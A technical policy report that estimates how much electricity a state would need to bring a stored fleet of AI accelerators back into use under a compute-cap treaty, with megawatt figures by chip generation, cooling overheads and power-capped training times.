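# Electric power as a limit on bringing a stored fleet of AI chips into use

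## The question and the electrical terms needed to answer it

Accelerators are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. Developers train the most capable AI systems on many thousands of them at once, in data centers that can use as much electricity as a city. Several groups have proposed international agreements that would limit AI development by limiting this computing. A compute cap is an agreed limit on how much AI computing a party may run in total or use in one training run.

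A state might comply with an agreed cap by putting AI accelerators into storage, then later decide to run them. It would already have the component that such agreements try hardest to control, but it would also need a supply of electricity. How much electricity would the stored fleet need, where could it come from, how long would each source take, and would other states notice?

### Where a stored fleet would come from

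No compute cap is in force, so the details here come from proposals. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the United States and China to pause frontier AI research, as Semafor reported in 2026. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarizes how the two countries would check on each other under that plan. Each would declare its computing resources, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and training runs would take place only in audited clusters.

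*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further and drafts a treaty article by article. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the single additions and multiplications that a computer performs). It would also require every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be moved into declared facilities. One H100-equivalent is the computing performance of a single Nvidia H100 GPU.

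Such a treaty could leave many working chips idle. If inspectors cannot establish what a cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off, and inspectors then continuously verify that it stays off. Surplus and defective chips count as functional until inspectors certify their destruction. Scher and colleagues would also let the treaty's executive council limit annual chip production, because a growing stockpile would let a party act sooner after withdrawing.

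Chips can also sit in storage undeclared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research organization Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Many of these are presumably at work in ordinary data centers rather than hidden in storage.

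Electricity is a constraint mainly for idle chips that are in crates, or whose hall's power now goes to another user. A crated accelerator needs a rack, a hall and an electrical connection. An accelerator still in its rack, with cooling and a live connection, needs little more than to be switched on.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time from the decision to break an agreement to the forbidden result. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where the negotiators of the 2015 deal with Iran aimed for a breakout time of about a year. In this report, the forbidden result is a finished training run above the cap, which is easier to define and comes sooner than the superintelligence that Scher and colleagues use.

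Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips. A violator would then have to manufacture new ones, which would be slow and conspicuous, so breakout would take longer. They did not think the delay was clearly worth the loss of useful computing. Storage falls between destruction and supervised use because the chips are still available, but the means to run them may not exist.

Before training can start, the state has to test the chips, mount them in racks, join them with a fast network, cool them, power them, and find the software, data and staff. Much of this work can go on side by side, so the slowest item sets the date:

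breakout time ≈ the longest of (electricity; building and cooling; chips and network; software and staff) + the length of the training run

This is slightly optimistic for the violator, because some steps have to wait for others. For example, engineers cannot test a cluster at full load until enough electricity is available to run it. But it shows why electricity may matter greatly or not at all. If the building takes a year and the power takes three months, getting a turbine sooner saves no time.

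The size of the forbidden run matters too. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak 8-bit rate, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. With 1,600 H100s, the larger run would also take 7.3 days if the work spread over them without loss. That many chips need only a few megawatts, so electricity would hardly delay anybody under a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP. It becomes a serious limit when the run is far larger, or when the state wants to run hundreds of thousands of accelerators together.

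Gan's model of an agreement between rival countries shows how much a delay would matter. It centers on the response window, the time a country has to act on the other's secret advance. Gan counts as compute "the chips, data centers, and electricity that a lab runs", so by that definition a stored accelerator is not yet compute. Each month the violator spends finding power therefore adds a month to the other side's window, provided the other side notices early. In Gan's worked example, which rests on assumed payoffs for both countries, cooperation is no longer worthwhile once the window falls below about seven months, so a difference of a few months in getting power would matter a lot.

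In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) applies similar reasoning to lawful withdrawal. Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that has enough chips for a run at the permitted limit but is only starting to build the facilities, so its timing depends on construction. The members need time to stay ahead of it, so Finke ties the notice period for withdrawal to the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far.

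### Power, energy and overhead

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and for large sites it is measured in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A data center campus that draws a steady 240 MW uses 240 MWh in an hour, 5,760 MWh in a day and about 2.1 million MWh in a year. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) estimates that an American home draws about 1.2 kilowatts on average, so the campus uses as much energy in a year as roughly 200,000 homes.

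Each of those homes can draw up to 10 kilowatts at a given moment, about eight times its average, and the grid has to supply many of them doing so at once. A country may therefore generate plenty of energy over a year and still run short of megawatts on a winter evening. Megawatts are the harder requirement for a stored fleet because a training cluster runs day and night, so it adds to demand even in the worst hour of the year.

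IT power is the power that servers, network equipment and storage draw. Facility power is the data center's total draw, including IT power, cooling and losses in the electrical equipment. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the ratio of facility energy to IT energy, usually over a year. Peak PUE is the same ratio for maximum power, and it tends to be higher because cooling equipment draws the most power in hot weather. For example, a hypothetical site with 100 MW of IT power, an average PUE of 1.2 and a peak PUE of 1.3 would draw 120 MW on average but need a supply of 130 MW.

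Operators usually rate a data center by its critical IT power, which is the most that its IT equipment may draw. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, cloud computing typically draws 50 to 60 percent of that rating and AI training more than 80 percent. Comparing a rating in a press release with a reading from the grid therefore requires adjusting the rating up for power used outside the IT equipment and down for IT equipment running below full load.

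### From the power station to the chip

Electricity reaches an accelerator through a chain of equipment. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe the part of the chain that begins at the utility's line, and the voltages given here come from them.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Generator | Turns fuel, falling water, wind or another source into electricity |
| Transmission line | Carries the electricity over long distances at more than 100,000 volts |
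| Substation | Connects the site to the line and holds the large transformers that lower the voltage to between 11,000 and 33,000 volts |
| Switchgear | Divides the supply among the halls and cuts off a circuit when too much current flows |
| Local transformer | Lowers the voltage again beside the hall, to 415 volts in the United States |
| Backup supply | Bridges an outage with batteries for a few minutes while diesel generators start |
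| Rack | Holds the servers, whose power supplies convert the current into the form that chips use |
| Cooling | Carries away the heat into which the chips turn nearly all their electricity |

Engineers change the voltage repeatedly because high voltage reduces the power lost in cables but is dangerous and needs heavy insulation. The power a cable carries is voltage times current, while the power it loses as heat grows with the square of the current. Carrying the same power at ten times the voltage therefore takes a tenth of the current and cuts the loss to a hundredth. Engineers keep the voltage high for as long as they can, then lower it near the building and again near the racks.

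These parts work in series, so one missing part cuts off power to everything after it. A campus that needs 150 MW might have two substation transformers, each able to carry about 80 MW, or three if the operator wants a spare. Without them, the generators can't supply the racks. Buyers can't always find such a transformer in stock, because manufacturers generally build each one to suit the line it will serve.

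Downstream of the substation, a missing part disables less of the site. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a Microsoft building with an estimated 48 MW of critical IT power in five halls, each divided into four sections. Each section has its own transformer, generator and batteries. Once the substation is live, a builder can therefore power up such a site one section at a time, and a state in a hurry could start part of its fleet before the rest.

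The backup supply is the only link that such a state might leave out. Commercial operators install spare units throughout, and typically two complete sets of batteries and distribution equipment, because they lose revenue and customers during an outage. An operator that only wants to finish a training run can save intermediate results and restart from the last copy after an occasional interruption. Omitting the backup would save equipment and perhaps time. The state could not omit cooling, because accelerators slow down and then shut off without it.

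### Capacity in the country, at the site and in the hall

A stored fleet of AI chips needs generation, transmission and data centers that are all working and connected to one another. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists these as separate things to build in the United States, and it names permits, approvals for transmission lines and grid connections as causes of delay. Public discussion often causes confusion by treating spare electricity as a single quantity.

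A country's generating capacity is the total electricity its power stations can produce at one time. Surplus electricity helps only if it is available when the chips need it and power lines can carry it to them.

The capacity the grid can deliver to one place depends on the lines and substations nearby. A region may have idle power stations at one end and no spare capacity on the lines at the other. Onsite generation, meaning a power plant at the data center, avoids the need for those lines but requires its own machines and fuel. A training run may also not need all its power in one place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers act as one, and mention sites with as few as 5,000 chips. A state that can split its run could look for many modest power supplies instead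 of one very large one, though it would have to equip and hide more sites.

Energized capacity is the number of megawatts that a site can draw today through equipment already installed and live. It is useful to a stored fleet only if it reaches a hall suited to accelerators, and many halls are not. Average racks once drew less than 10 kilowatts, whereas Nvidia's GB200 rack, with 72 GPUs, draws about 130 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling piped to the chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta demolished a building under construction because it was designed for low power density, and replaced it with a new design. Meta presumably had power on order for that site but lacked a building that could deliver enough of it to each rack and remove the heat.

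Microsoft ran into the same gap with chips it already had. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* quotes Satya Nadella, the chief executive, saying that he lacked "warm shells to plug into" and that the supply of chips was no longer his problem. A warm shell is a building with a utility connection ready, in which the tenant installs the electrical and cooling equipment. Nadella was describing a commercial bottleneck in the United States, where builders wait their turn for permits and equipment. A government that treats the matter as an emergency could move ahead of them. Still, even without a ban on using them, one of the richest companies in the world had accelerators that it could not switch on.

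This report sorts the time from the decision to live electricity into three bands. "Weeks" means under about three months, "months" means three to eighteen months, and "years" means anything longer. The three-month boundary is relevant to inspection because the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted has each party update its register of chip clusters at least every 90 days. A state that found power within weeks could therefore have its fleet running before the next update was due.

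## Data sheets and site measurements: megawatts per 100,000 accelerators

The electricity a stored fleet needs depends on how many chips it contains, how much their servers draw, and how much everything around the servers adds. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centers puts these together in two steps:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

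The factor of 1.14 allows for IT equipment outside the AI servers, such as network switches and storage. Epoch AI chose it after consulting experts and studying the reference design for Nvidia's GB200 rack, and uses it for every type of chip. Its default peak PUE is 1.2 for the largest cloud firms, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators. With both factors applied, a site needs about 1.4 to 1.6 times the power its AI servers draw.

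### The sum for 100,000 H100s

Nvidia sells the H100 in a server called the DGX H100, which holds eight of them. The data sheet from Nvidia puts the server's maximum power at about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per GPU. For 100,000 GPUs:

- The servers draw 100,000 × 1.275 kW = 127.5 MW.
- All the IT equipment draws 127.5 × 1.14 = 145 MW.
- The facility draws 145 × 1.2 = 174 MW at a large cloud firm, or 145 × 1.4 = 203 MW elsewhere.

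Figures of about 130 MW for the same number of chips match the first line, so they appear to cover only the servers. Multiplying the chip's 700-watt rating by 100,000 gives only 70 MW, because it leaves out the processors, memory, network adapters and fans in the same servers. Each figure is correct for the equipment it covers, but the state has to supply the amount in the last line. With 130 MW, it could run 64 to 75 percent of the fleet at full power.

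### A check against Meta's 150 MW cluster

Meta's *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW site where the company installed about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. The site could hold 108,000 H100s or 74,000 GB200s at full power, according to the paper's calculations. Meta fitted in about 9,000 more GB200s by running each GPU below its maximum power.

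The 150 MW appears to exclude cooling, which matters when comparing it with the formula. Meta has five buildings at the site, each with four halls, and each hall has three main switchboards, for a total of 60. The company historically allowed 2.5 MW of IT equipment per switchboard, which gives exactly 150 MW. The paper's notation also defines the total as an IT power budget. Each switchboard is rated at about 3 MW, including 0.3 MW that the planners set aside for cooling and other mechanical equipment, so the whole site could draw about 180 MW through its switchboards. Comparisons with other facilities should add the cooling.

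For H100s, the formula does well. It predicts that 150 MW of IT power would run 103,000 of them, about 5 percent fewer than Meta's 108,000. Meta gets to its number by another route, though. It budgets only 1.11 kilowatts per H100 in the rack, 13 percent below the data sheet's maximum, and then sets aside more than Epoch AI does for the network, storage and ordinary servers. The two differences largely cancel. (Meta's printed rack budget would actually allow about 116,000 H100s, and the paper does not explain why its total is lower.)

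The formula fits less closely for GB200s. Meta raised its IT allowance for these chips to 2.7 MW per switchboard, or 162 MW in all. The formula predicts that this would power 85,000 GB200s, whereas Meta's figure at full power is 74,000. Part of the difference comes from Meta's design, which doubles the network capacity between servers and gives each GPU its own CPU, while Nvidia's standard rack has one CPU for every two GPUs. Meta also reserves 10 MW for bringing the site into service. The formula seems accurate to within about 15 percent, which is enough to tell a 150 MW problem from a 300 MW one, but not to determine whether a particular site can support the last few thousand chips.

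An estimate based on energy use gives a similar figure. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, estimate that H100s use 8.8 joules, including cooling, for each token, or fragment of text, on which they train Llama 3 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so an H100 running at 54 percent of its peak 16-bit rate, as in their benchmark, processes about 220 tokens a second and accounts for about 1.9 kilowatts at the utility meter. The formula gives 1.7 to 2.0 kilowatts. Patel and Nishball measured the speed but estimated the power, so the agreement is partly between two estimates.

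### The figures by chip generation

The next table applies the formula to several generations of chip. For the GB200, Nvidia's user guide lists about 120 kilowatts for a rack of 72 GPUs, a little below the 130 kilowatts that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues gave. For the GB300, Lenovo lists 135 kilowatts for its version of the rack. For Rubin, which Nvidia began shipping in 2026, Nvidia uses a figure of 227 kilowatts per rack at the highest power setting.

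The table compares chips' computing power in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate of 1,979 trillion per second. These rates exclude sparsity, a feature that doubles the advertised rate by skipping some of the numbers, because training runs seldom use it.

| Accelerator | Watts per chip | Server or rack power | IT MW per 100,000 chips (facility MW) | H100-equivalents per chip | IT MW per 100,000 H100-equivalents |
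|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100* | 400 | 6.5 kW for 8 | 93 (111–130) | 0.32 | 294 |
| H100 | 700 | 10.2 kW for 8 | 145 (174–203) | 1 | 145 |
| GB200 | 1,200 | 120 kW for 72 | 190 (228–266) | 2.5 | 76 |
| GB300 | 1,100* | 135 kW for 72 | 214 (257–299) | 2.3 | 94 |
| Rubin | 2,300* | 227 kW for 72 | 359 (431–503) | 8.8 | 41 |
| Google Ironwood* | about 950 | – | about 165 (200) | 2.3 | about 71 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C* | – | about 560 kW for 384 | 146–166 (175–232) | 0.76 | 192–219 |

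An asterisk marks an estimate or a less certain figure. The A100 and Ascend 910C rows use commonly quoted ratings and are the roughest in the table. The Ascend row gives a range because the figure for the 384-chip system may already include much of the network, which the factor of 1.14 would then count twice.

Lenovo's figure of 1,100 watts for a GB300 chip looks low. At that wattage, the GPUs would draw only 59 percent of the rack's power, whereas Ardestani and colleagues say that GPUs typically account for more than 70 percent. This doesn't affect the megawatt totals, which are calculated from the power of the whole rack.

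According to a press report, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, Nvidia raised Rubin's power rating from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts per GPU to get more speed. At that rating, the GPUs would draw a plausible 73 percent of the rack's 227 kilowatts. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a plan from the server maker Supermicro, offers a better check on the total. It allots 5 MW to a block of 1,152 Rubin GPUs with its network, storage and cooling. The formula, with a peak PUE of 1.2, gives 4.97 MW for the same block.

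On its product page, Nvidia gives a much lower figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs in 100 MW, or 2.5 kilowatts each, although the rack alone takes 3.15 kilowatts per GPU at its highest setting. The lower figure depends on MaxLPS, a combination of site design and software that moves power between racks as their needs change. This works best when some racks are less busy than others. In a large training run, nearly all the racks are busy at the same time, and Nvidia acknowledges that training leaves less headroom than inference, the everyday running of finished models. The higher figure is therefore safer for a state that wants to train models.

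### Google's chips

Google doesn't sell its TPUs in ordinary servers with a power rating on the data sheet, so the Ironwood row is derived from estimates for a site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a building that opened there around the end of June 2026 added 79 MW of IT power and 111,000 H100-equivalents. That is 71 MW per 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Google Provides Detailed Insight on Next-Gen “Ironwood” TPU Superpod* (Mujtaba, 2025) gives the chip's peak rate as 4,614 trillion operations per second, or 2.3 H100-equivalents. If the building contains only Ironwood chips, each would need about 1.66 kilowatts of IT power.

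Epoch AI infers the building's power from its cooling equipment and the type of chip from what Google probably had at the time, so these figures don't independently measure the chip's efficiency. They do show how much a change of chips can increase computing capacity within the same electrical supply. By the same estimates, the first building at Omaha, which opened in 2024, also takes 79 MW but holds only about 40,000 H100-equivalents.

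Google has announced a newer training chip, the TPU 8t. Google says in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that a group of 9,600 chips delivers nearly three times the computing of the previous generation's group, which probably overstates the gain. StorageReview reports 121 quintillion 4-bit operations per second for the new group, while 9,216 Ironwood chips at the rate above would manage about 42.5 quintillion operations. That ratio is 2.8, so Google seems to be comparing 4-bit operations with higher-precision operations on the older chips. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed the TPU 8t as coming soon, and few would be available to store yet.

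### Why each chip needs more power and each calculation less

According to these ratings, a Rubin GPU draws more than three times as much power as an H100 but does nearly nine times as much 8-bit arithmetic. Manufacturers have raised the watts per chip by putting more circuitry and memory into each package and running it harder, but newer manufacturing processes reduce the energy of each operation. Packing many GPUs close together also saves energy, because moving data farther takes more power.

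The power used by the equipment around each chip has also grown more slowly than the chip's own. GPUs account for 55 percent of the maximum power of the eight-GPU DGX H100 server, and for 72 percent of the power of the GB200 rack. A fleet's total power therefore rises by a smaller percentage than the rated power of its chips. From the H100 to the GB200, chip power rises by 71 percent and server power per chip by 31 percent. The 31 percent is somewhat too low because the H100 server's figure is a maximum, while the GB200 rack's is closer to typical use. Meta's rack budgets, which treat the two chips more similarly, show a 41 percent increase.

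The gains here seem real, although peak rates on a data sheet can exaggerate what a new chip does in practice. Ardestani and colleagues projected, from simulations of large training runs, that a GB200 at full power would do 2.5 times the work of an H100. The same 150 MW site would do only 1.7 times as much training, because it could power fewer of the newer chips, compared with the formula's estimate of 1.9 times.

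The GB300 is newer than the GB200, but by Lenovo's figures it needs more power for the same 8-bit computing. Its main gain is in 4-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for running models than for training them. Nvidia projects that training one very large model in a month will take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as GB200 GPUs. By the formula, the Rubin GPUs would need a little under half as much power in total. Nvidia sells these chips, and its projection is for a type of model that suits the hardware.

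### An old stockpile

Two stockpiles with the same computing capacity can need very different amounts of power. A treaty might count 100,000 H100-equivalents in each of two countries. The first country might hold them as 317,000 A100s, which need 294 MW of IT power, and the second as about 11,300 Rubin GPUs in 157 racks, which need 41 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the first country would need about 410 MW in total and the second about 57 MW.

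The gap could be wider in a real training run. As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier developers now train in an 8-bit floating-point format. The A100 can't use that format, so it would have to train in 16-bit, at half its 8-bit rate. The H100 gains less than a factor of two from the 8-bit format. In Patel and Nishball's benchmarks of Llama 3 405B, it reached about 43 percent of its 8-bit peak and 54 percent of its 16-bit peak, so training in 8-bit was about 1.6 times as fast. If A100s also reached 54 percent of their 16-bit peak, matching 100,000 H100s training in 8-bit would take about 500,000 A100s and 470 MW of IT power.

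A state short of electricity would start its newest chips first. With 100 MW of IT power, it could run about 34,000 H100-equivalents using A100s, 69,000 using H100s, 130,000 using GB200s or 246,000 using Rubin GPUs. The oldest chips might stay in storage, even though inspectors had counted them all. A chip count that doesn't list models is therefore a poor guide to how much computing a given power supply could bring back.

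If an agreement stopped chip production, newer and more efficient chips would not replace those in the stockpile. But software can improve while the hardware sits in storage. Patel and Nishball found that, during 2024, updates to Nvidia's software raised the training speed of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, by 57 percent in 16-bit arithmetic on the same number of H100s. With such updates, the fleet would need about the same number of megawatts, but each training run would finish sooner and use less energy.

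Older chips are easier to house. Meta's plan allows 17.7 kilowatts for a rack of 16 H100s, while Lenovo's GB300 rack needs 135. A hall built for racks of about 10 kilowatts could take one H100 server per rack if it had enough floor space and cooling. Some newer chips can also go in less dense racks. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* puts four eight-GPU B300 servers in a rack of about 56 kilowatts, and the owner can spread them out further to suit the building. That is 1.75 kilowatts per GPU, close to the GB300 rack's 1.88, so spreading the chips out takes little or no extra power.

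### Less efficient Chinese chips

China is the country most likely to hold a large stockpile of AI chips not made by Nvidia. A Huawei Ascend 910C has about three quarters of an H100's peak computing rate, and its system draws somewhat more power per chip. By the table's estimates, 910Cs need 1.3 to 1.5 times as much IT power as H100s for the same computing, 2.5 to 2.9 times as much as GB200s, and about five times as much as Rubin.

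An Ascend fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 190 to 220 MW for its IT equipment, and perhaps 230 to 310 MW for the whole facility. That is a large industrial load, but a single ordinary power station could supply it. The handicap is more serious for larger fleets. One million H100-equivalents would need 2.3 to 3.1 GW with Ascend chips, compared with about 0.5 GW with Rubin GPUs. Like the A100, the 910C lacks 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so it could fall further behind in runs that depend on that format.

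Huawei's next series, the Ascend 950, adds that format, with an announced peak rate of about one quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly half the H100's. To match the H100's efficiency, its servers would have to draw no more than about 640 watts per chip, half what H100 servers draw. If they draw more, a fleet of Ascend 950s would still need more electricity than H100s for the same training.

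### Cooling method and season

The estimates so far have used a single multiplier for cooling overhead, either 1.2 or 1.4. For 145 MW of IT equipment, the difference between the two is 29 MW. The right multiplier depends on how heat leaves the chips and then the building.

Air cooling uses fans to blow air through the servers, and the building has to supply that air at a suitable temperature. Liquid cooling pumps water or another coolant through metal plates fixed to the chips. Water carries far more heat than the same volume of air and can cool the chips even when it is fairly warm. Lenovo's GB300 rack releases about 90 percent of its heat to liquid and 10 percent to air, and accepts water as warm as 45°C.

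Three types of equipment then commonly get the heat out of the building:

- Chillers refrigerate the cooling water. They work in any weather but use the most electricity.
- Evaporative towers let some of the water evaporate, which carries heat away. They need much less electricity than chillers but a steady supply of water.
- Dry coolers pass the water through radiators with fans. They use little electricity and almost no water, but can't cool the water below the temperature of the outside air.

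Warm-water liquid cooling matters mostly because it makes dry coolers usable. Conventional chillers produce water at 6 to 10°C, which dry coolers can match only in cold weather. Outside air is nearly always below 45°C, and Lenovo says that in most climates a site can bypass its chillers for most of the year. Nvidia says a site in Ireland might need some extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona might need it for much of the year and full mechanical cooling in the worst heat.

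Average PUE varies between operators. Epoch AI cites 1.44 from a survey of data centers of at least 30 MW, 1.35 for a typical site that rents space to customers, and 1.09 across Google's data centers in 2025. Peak values run slightly higher than these averages, and Epoch AI expects higher peaks at sites cooled by air than at those that use evaporation. The 100,000 H100s would draw 158 MW at Google's average PUE and 209 MW at the survey's average.

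PUE can be misleading for comparing air and liquid cooling. Server fans count as IT equipment, so removing them lowers the IT power as well as the total. A liquid-cooled site might then use less electricity without having a better PUE, so total megawatts are a safer comparison.

Ardestani and colleagues tracked the daily peak of mechanical power on one switchboard at Meta's site through the first ten months of 2025. It rose in summer and for short periods exceeded what the planners had expected. A state in a hurry could start a fleet in autumn with less power than the peak figure, but a run that lasted until July would need the rest or have to slow down on hot afternoons.

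Meta also ran liquid-cooled chips in ordinary air-cooled halls. GB200s need liquid, but the halls had no water supply for the racks, so Meta placed two cooling racks beside each GPU rack. These circulate liquid through the GPU rack and release the heat into the hall's air. They add only about 3 percent to server power but take up two thirds of the floor space in each group of three racks. A state with liquid-cooled chips and older halls could do the same if it had the cooling racks and the halls could remove the heat.

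### What the meter would show

Nearly all the figures so far are ratings, and equipment seldom draws exactly its rated power. Nvidia describes rated power as a planning value and "not a prediction of observed workload power". Designers use it to choose cables and cooling equipment that can handle heavy use.

Ardestani and colleagues provided each of Meta's GB200 racks with 49.2 kilowatts, 68 percent of the sum of its components' maximum draws. Meta split each group of 72 GPUs between two racks, with 36 in each, and planned for 960 watts per GPU. If every component in a rack drew its maximum at once, the rack would need 72.1 kilowatts. Allowing for the levels at which the components normally work reduces this to 56.0 kilowatts. The further reduction to 49.2 kilowatts was made because the components rarely reach their highest levels together.

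The engineers then checked the plan against measurements. They compared the racks' built-in power meters with an oscilloscope and with sensors on the electrical panels upstream, and found that the built-in meters read too high. After correcting for this, they had room to raise each GPU from 960 to 1,020 watts within nearly the same rack budget. Because the load fell unevenly across the switchboards, 5 to 10 percent of the site's power was still left unused on circuits where Meta could not easily add more GPUs.

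Equipment can also exceed its rating for short periods. Lenovo's 135-kilowatt GB300 rack may reach 155 kilowatts, depending on the workload. Google's slides from Hot Chips (2025), a chip design conference, describe a continuous baseline mode for its TPU racks and a higher-power mode for short bursts, with automatic limits that keep jobs within the power the data center can provide. Circuit breakers tolerate brief overloads too. One of Meta's electrical panels could carry a 10 percent overload for 17 minutes, but would cut off the supply within a minute at 40 percent.

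Training also makes a site's power draw swing widely, because thousands of GPUs calculate together and then partly pause while they exchange results. These swings can disturb the grid and damage equipment. Meta addressed this with software that gives the GPUs meaningless calculations during the pauses, which can keep each one drawing nearly 800 watts and slows training by less than 3 percent. A state that used this method would need to supply close to peak power for the whole run, because the pauses would no longer lower its average draw.

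## Power-limit experiments: training with too little electricity for the whole fleet

A state that finds only part of the electricity its fleet needs can still train a model, but the run takes longer. Its length follows from four quantities:

run time = total computation ÷ (active chips × peak rate per chip × utilization)

This example uses a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, which is 500 times the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. An H100 has a peak rate of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, meaning that the run achieves 40 percent of the peak rate, 100,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^19 operations per second and finish in 146 days. The next table uses the facility power worked out earlier for a large cloud firm, 174 MW, and assumes that the state switches off the servers it can't power.

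| Share of fleet powered | H100s running | Facility power | Run time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 174 MW | 146 days | 610,000 MWh |
| Half | 50,000 | 87 MW | 293 days | 610,000 MWh |
| A quarter | 25,000 | 44 MW | 585 days | 610,000 MWh |

The total energy is the same in every row because halving the power doubles the length of the run. It is about what 58,000 American homes use in a year, and a less efficient facility would need about 710,000 MWh. Even a small country generates far more than that, so a shortage of megawatts lengthens the run rather than preventing it. The question is how much of the delay the state can avoid.

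Better software can avoid much of the delay. At the 54 percent utilization in Patel and Nishball's 16-bit benchmarks, the full fleet would finish in 108 days. Training in 8-bit at the speed they measured would take the full fleet 68 days, so half the fleet could finish in 136 days, which is still sooner than the table shows for the whole fleet. A run on 100,000 chips would probably do somewhat worse than the benchmarks, because it would lose more time to communication and breakdowns.

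The formula also assumes that twice as many chips do twice as much work. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) reports a smaller gain for FourCastNet, a weather-forecasting model. Training took 20.7 hours on 32 H100 GPUs and 32.3 hours on 16, so halving the number of chips made the run 1.56 times as long rather than twice as long. The 32-GPU run used 20 percent more energy. The comparison isn't exact, because the larger group also processed twice as many examples per step, and large language models usually divide among chips better than a small weather model. Still, a state with too little power would lose a little less output than the formula predicts, because the chips it leaves off would have contributed less than their share.

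### Fewer chips at full power, or more chips at less

A state without enough electricity for all its chips can run some at full power and leave the rest off, or run more of them at a lower power limit.

A lower limit can be worthwhile because a chip's last few percent of speed are expensive. The power a chip uses for switching grows with its clock frequency times the square of its voltage, and above a certain frequency the voltage has to rise too. Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026), in *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs*, fitted this behavior for four Nvidia chips. Below a transition frequency f_t, power rises in a straight line. Above it, the fitted curve is

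power = W₀ + a₁f + a₂(f − f_t)²

where f is the clock frequency, W₀ is the power the chip draws whatever its speed, and a₂ measures how steeply the extra cost climbs. If speed is proportional to frequency, the frequency that gives the most work per watt is

f* = √(f_t² + W₀/a₂)

Afzal and colleagues give a shorter approximation, √(W₀/a₂). In both versions, the chip should run faster when fixed power is higher, because a slower chip does less work for the same fixed power. For a whole data center, fixed power also includes the processors, memory and network equipment that each GPU needs. A power limit that is best for the chip alone is therefore too low for the site.

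Meta solved this problem for its 150 MW cluster of GB200s. Ardestani and colleagues looked for the power limit p that gives the highest total speed:

total speed = number of GPUs × speed per GPU at p

number of GPUs = site power ÷ (p + fixed server power per GPU + network power per GPU)

They also applied a constant safety factor, which doesn't change the best p. Because the site power is fixed, the best limit is the one that gives the highest performance per watt of total power. A state with more chips than it can power faces the same problem.

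| Limit per GB200 | Speed per GPU | Speed of the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | baseline | baseline |
| 1,000 W | 5% lower | 9% higher |
| 900 W | 12% lower | 6% higher |

The optimum power limit is near 1,000 watts per GPU. Ardestani and colleagues calculated that at the 960 watts in Meta's plan, the site could power 86,000 GPUs instead of 74,000 and train about 11 percent faster. Meta's data on individual operations help explain the shape of the curve. Memory bandwidth stays constant down to 1,000 watts but is 15 percent lower at 800, and the limit hardly affects the phases in which GPUs exchange data.

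Meta projected all the speeds in the table by simulating large training runs before the chips arrived. The later rack measurements confirmed the power budget and let Meta raise the limit to 1,020 watts. Meta didn't publish a test of the whole cluster at 1,200, 1,000 and 900 watts, so the 9 percent gain remains a forecast.

### Tests on H100s and H200s

The Erlangen National High Performance Computing Center, a German university facility, measured the speed of H100s and H200s in two groups of tests. Both groups covered power limits from 200 watts to the full 700 in steps of 100. The H200 has the same computing circuits as the H100 but larger and faster memory.

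In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues ran two extreme workloads on 16 GPUs of each type, 50 times per GPU at each power limit. One multiplied large matrices, which keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, and the other mostly moved data to and from memory. For matrix multiplication, raising the limit from 200 to 400 watts greatly increased the speed, while each 100-watt step between 500 and 700 added only about 10 percent. In the memory test, an H100 kept its full bandwidth even at a 200-watt limit, but an H200 needed about 550 watts to reach its higher peak. The H200 also exceeded the 200-watt limit, drawing about 250 watts.

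*AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) reports tests on four linked GPUs in one server, using workloads closer to what a state would run. The percentages below compare its throughput figures at two low power limits with those at 700 watts.

| Training workload | H100 at 400 W | H100 at 200 W | H200 at 400 W | H200 at 200 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | 96% | 57% | 75% | 30% |
| Stable Diffusion v2 (image generation) | 91% | 47% | 74% | 27% |
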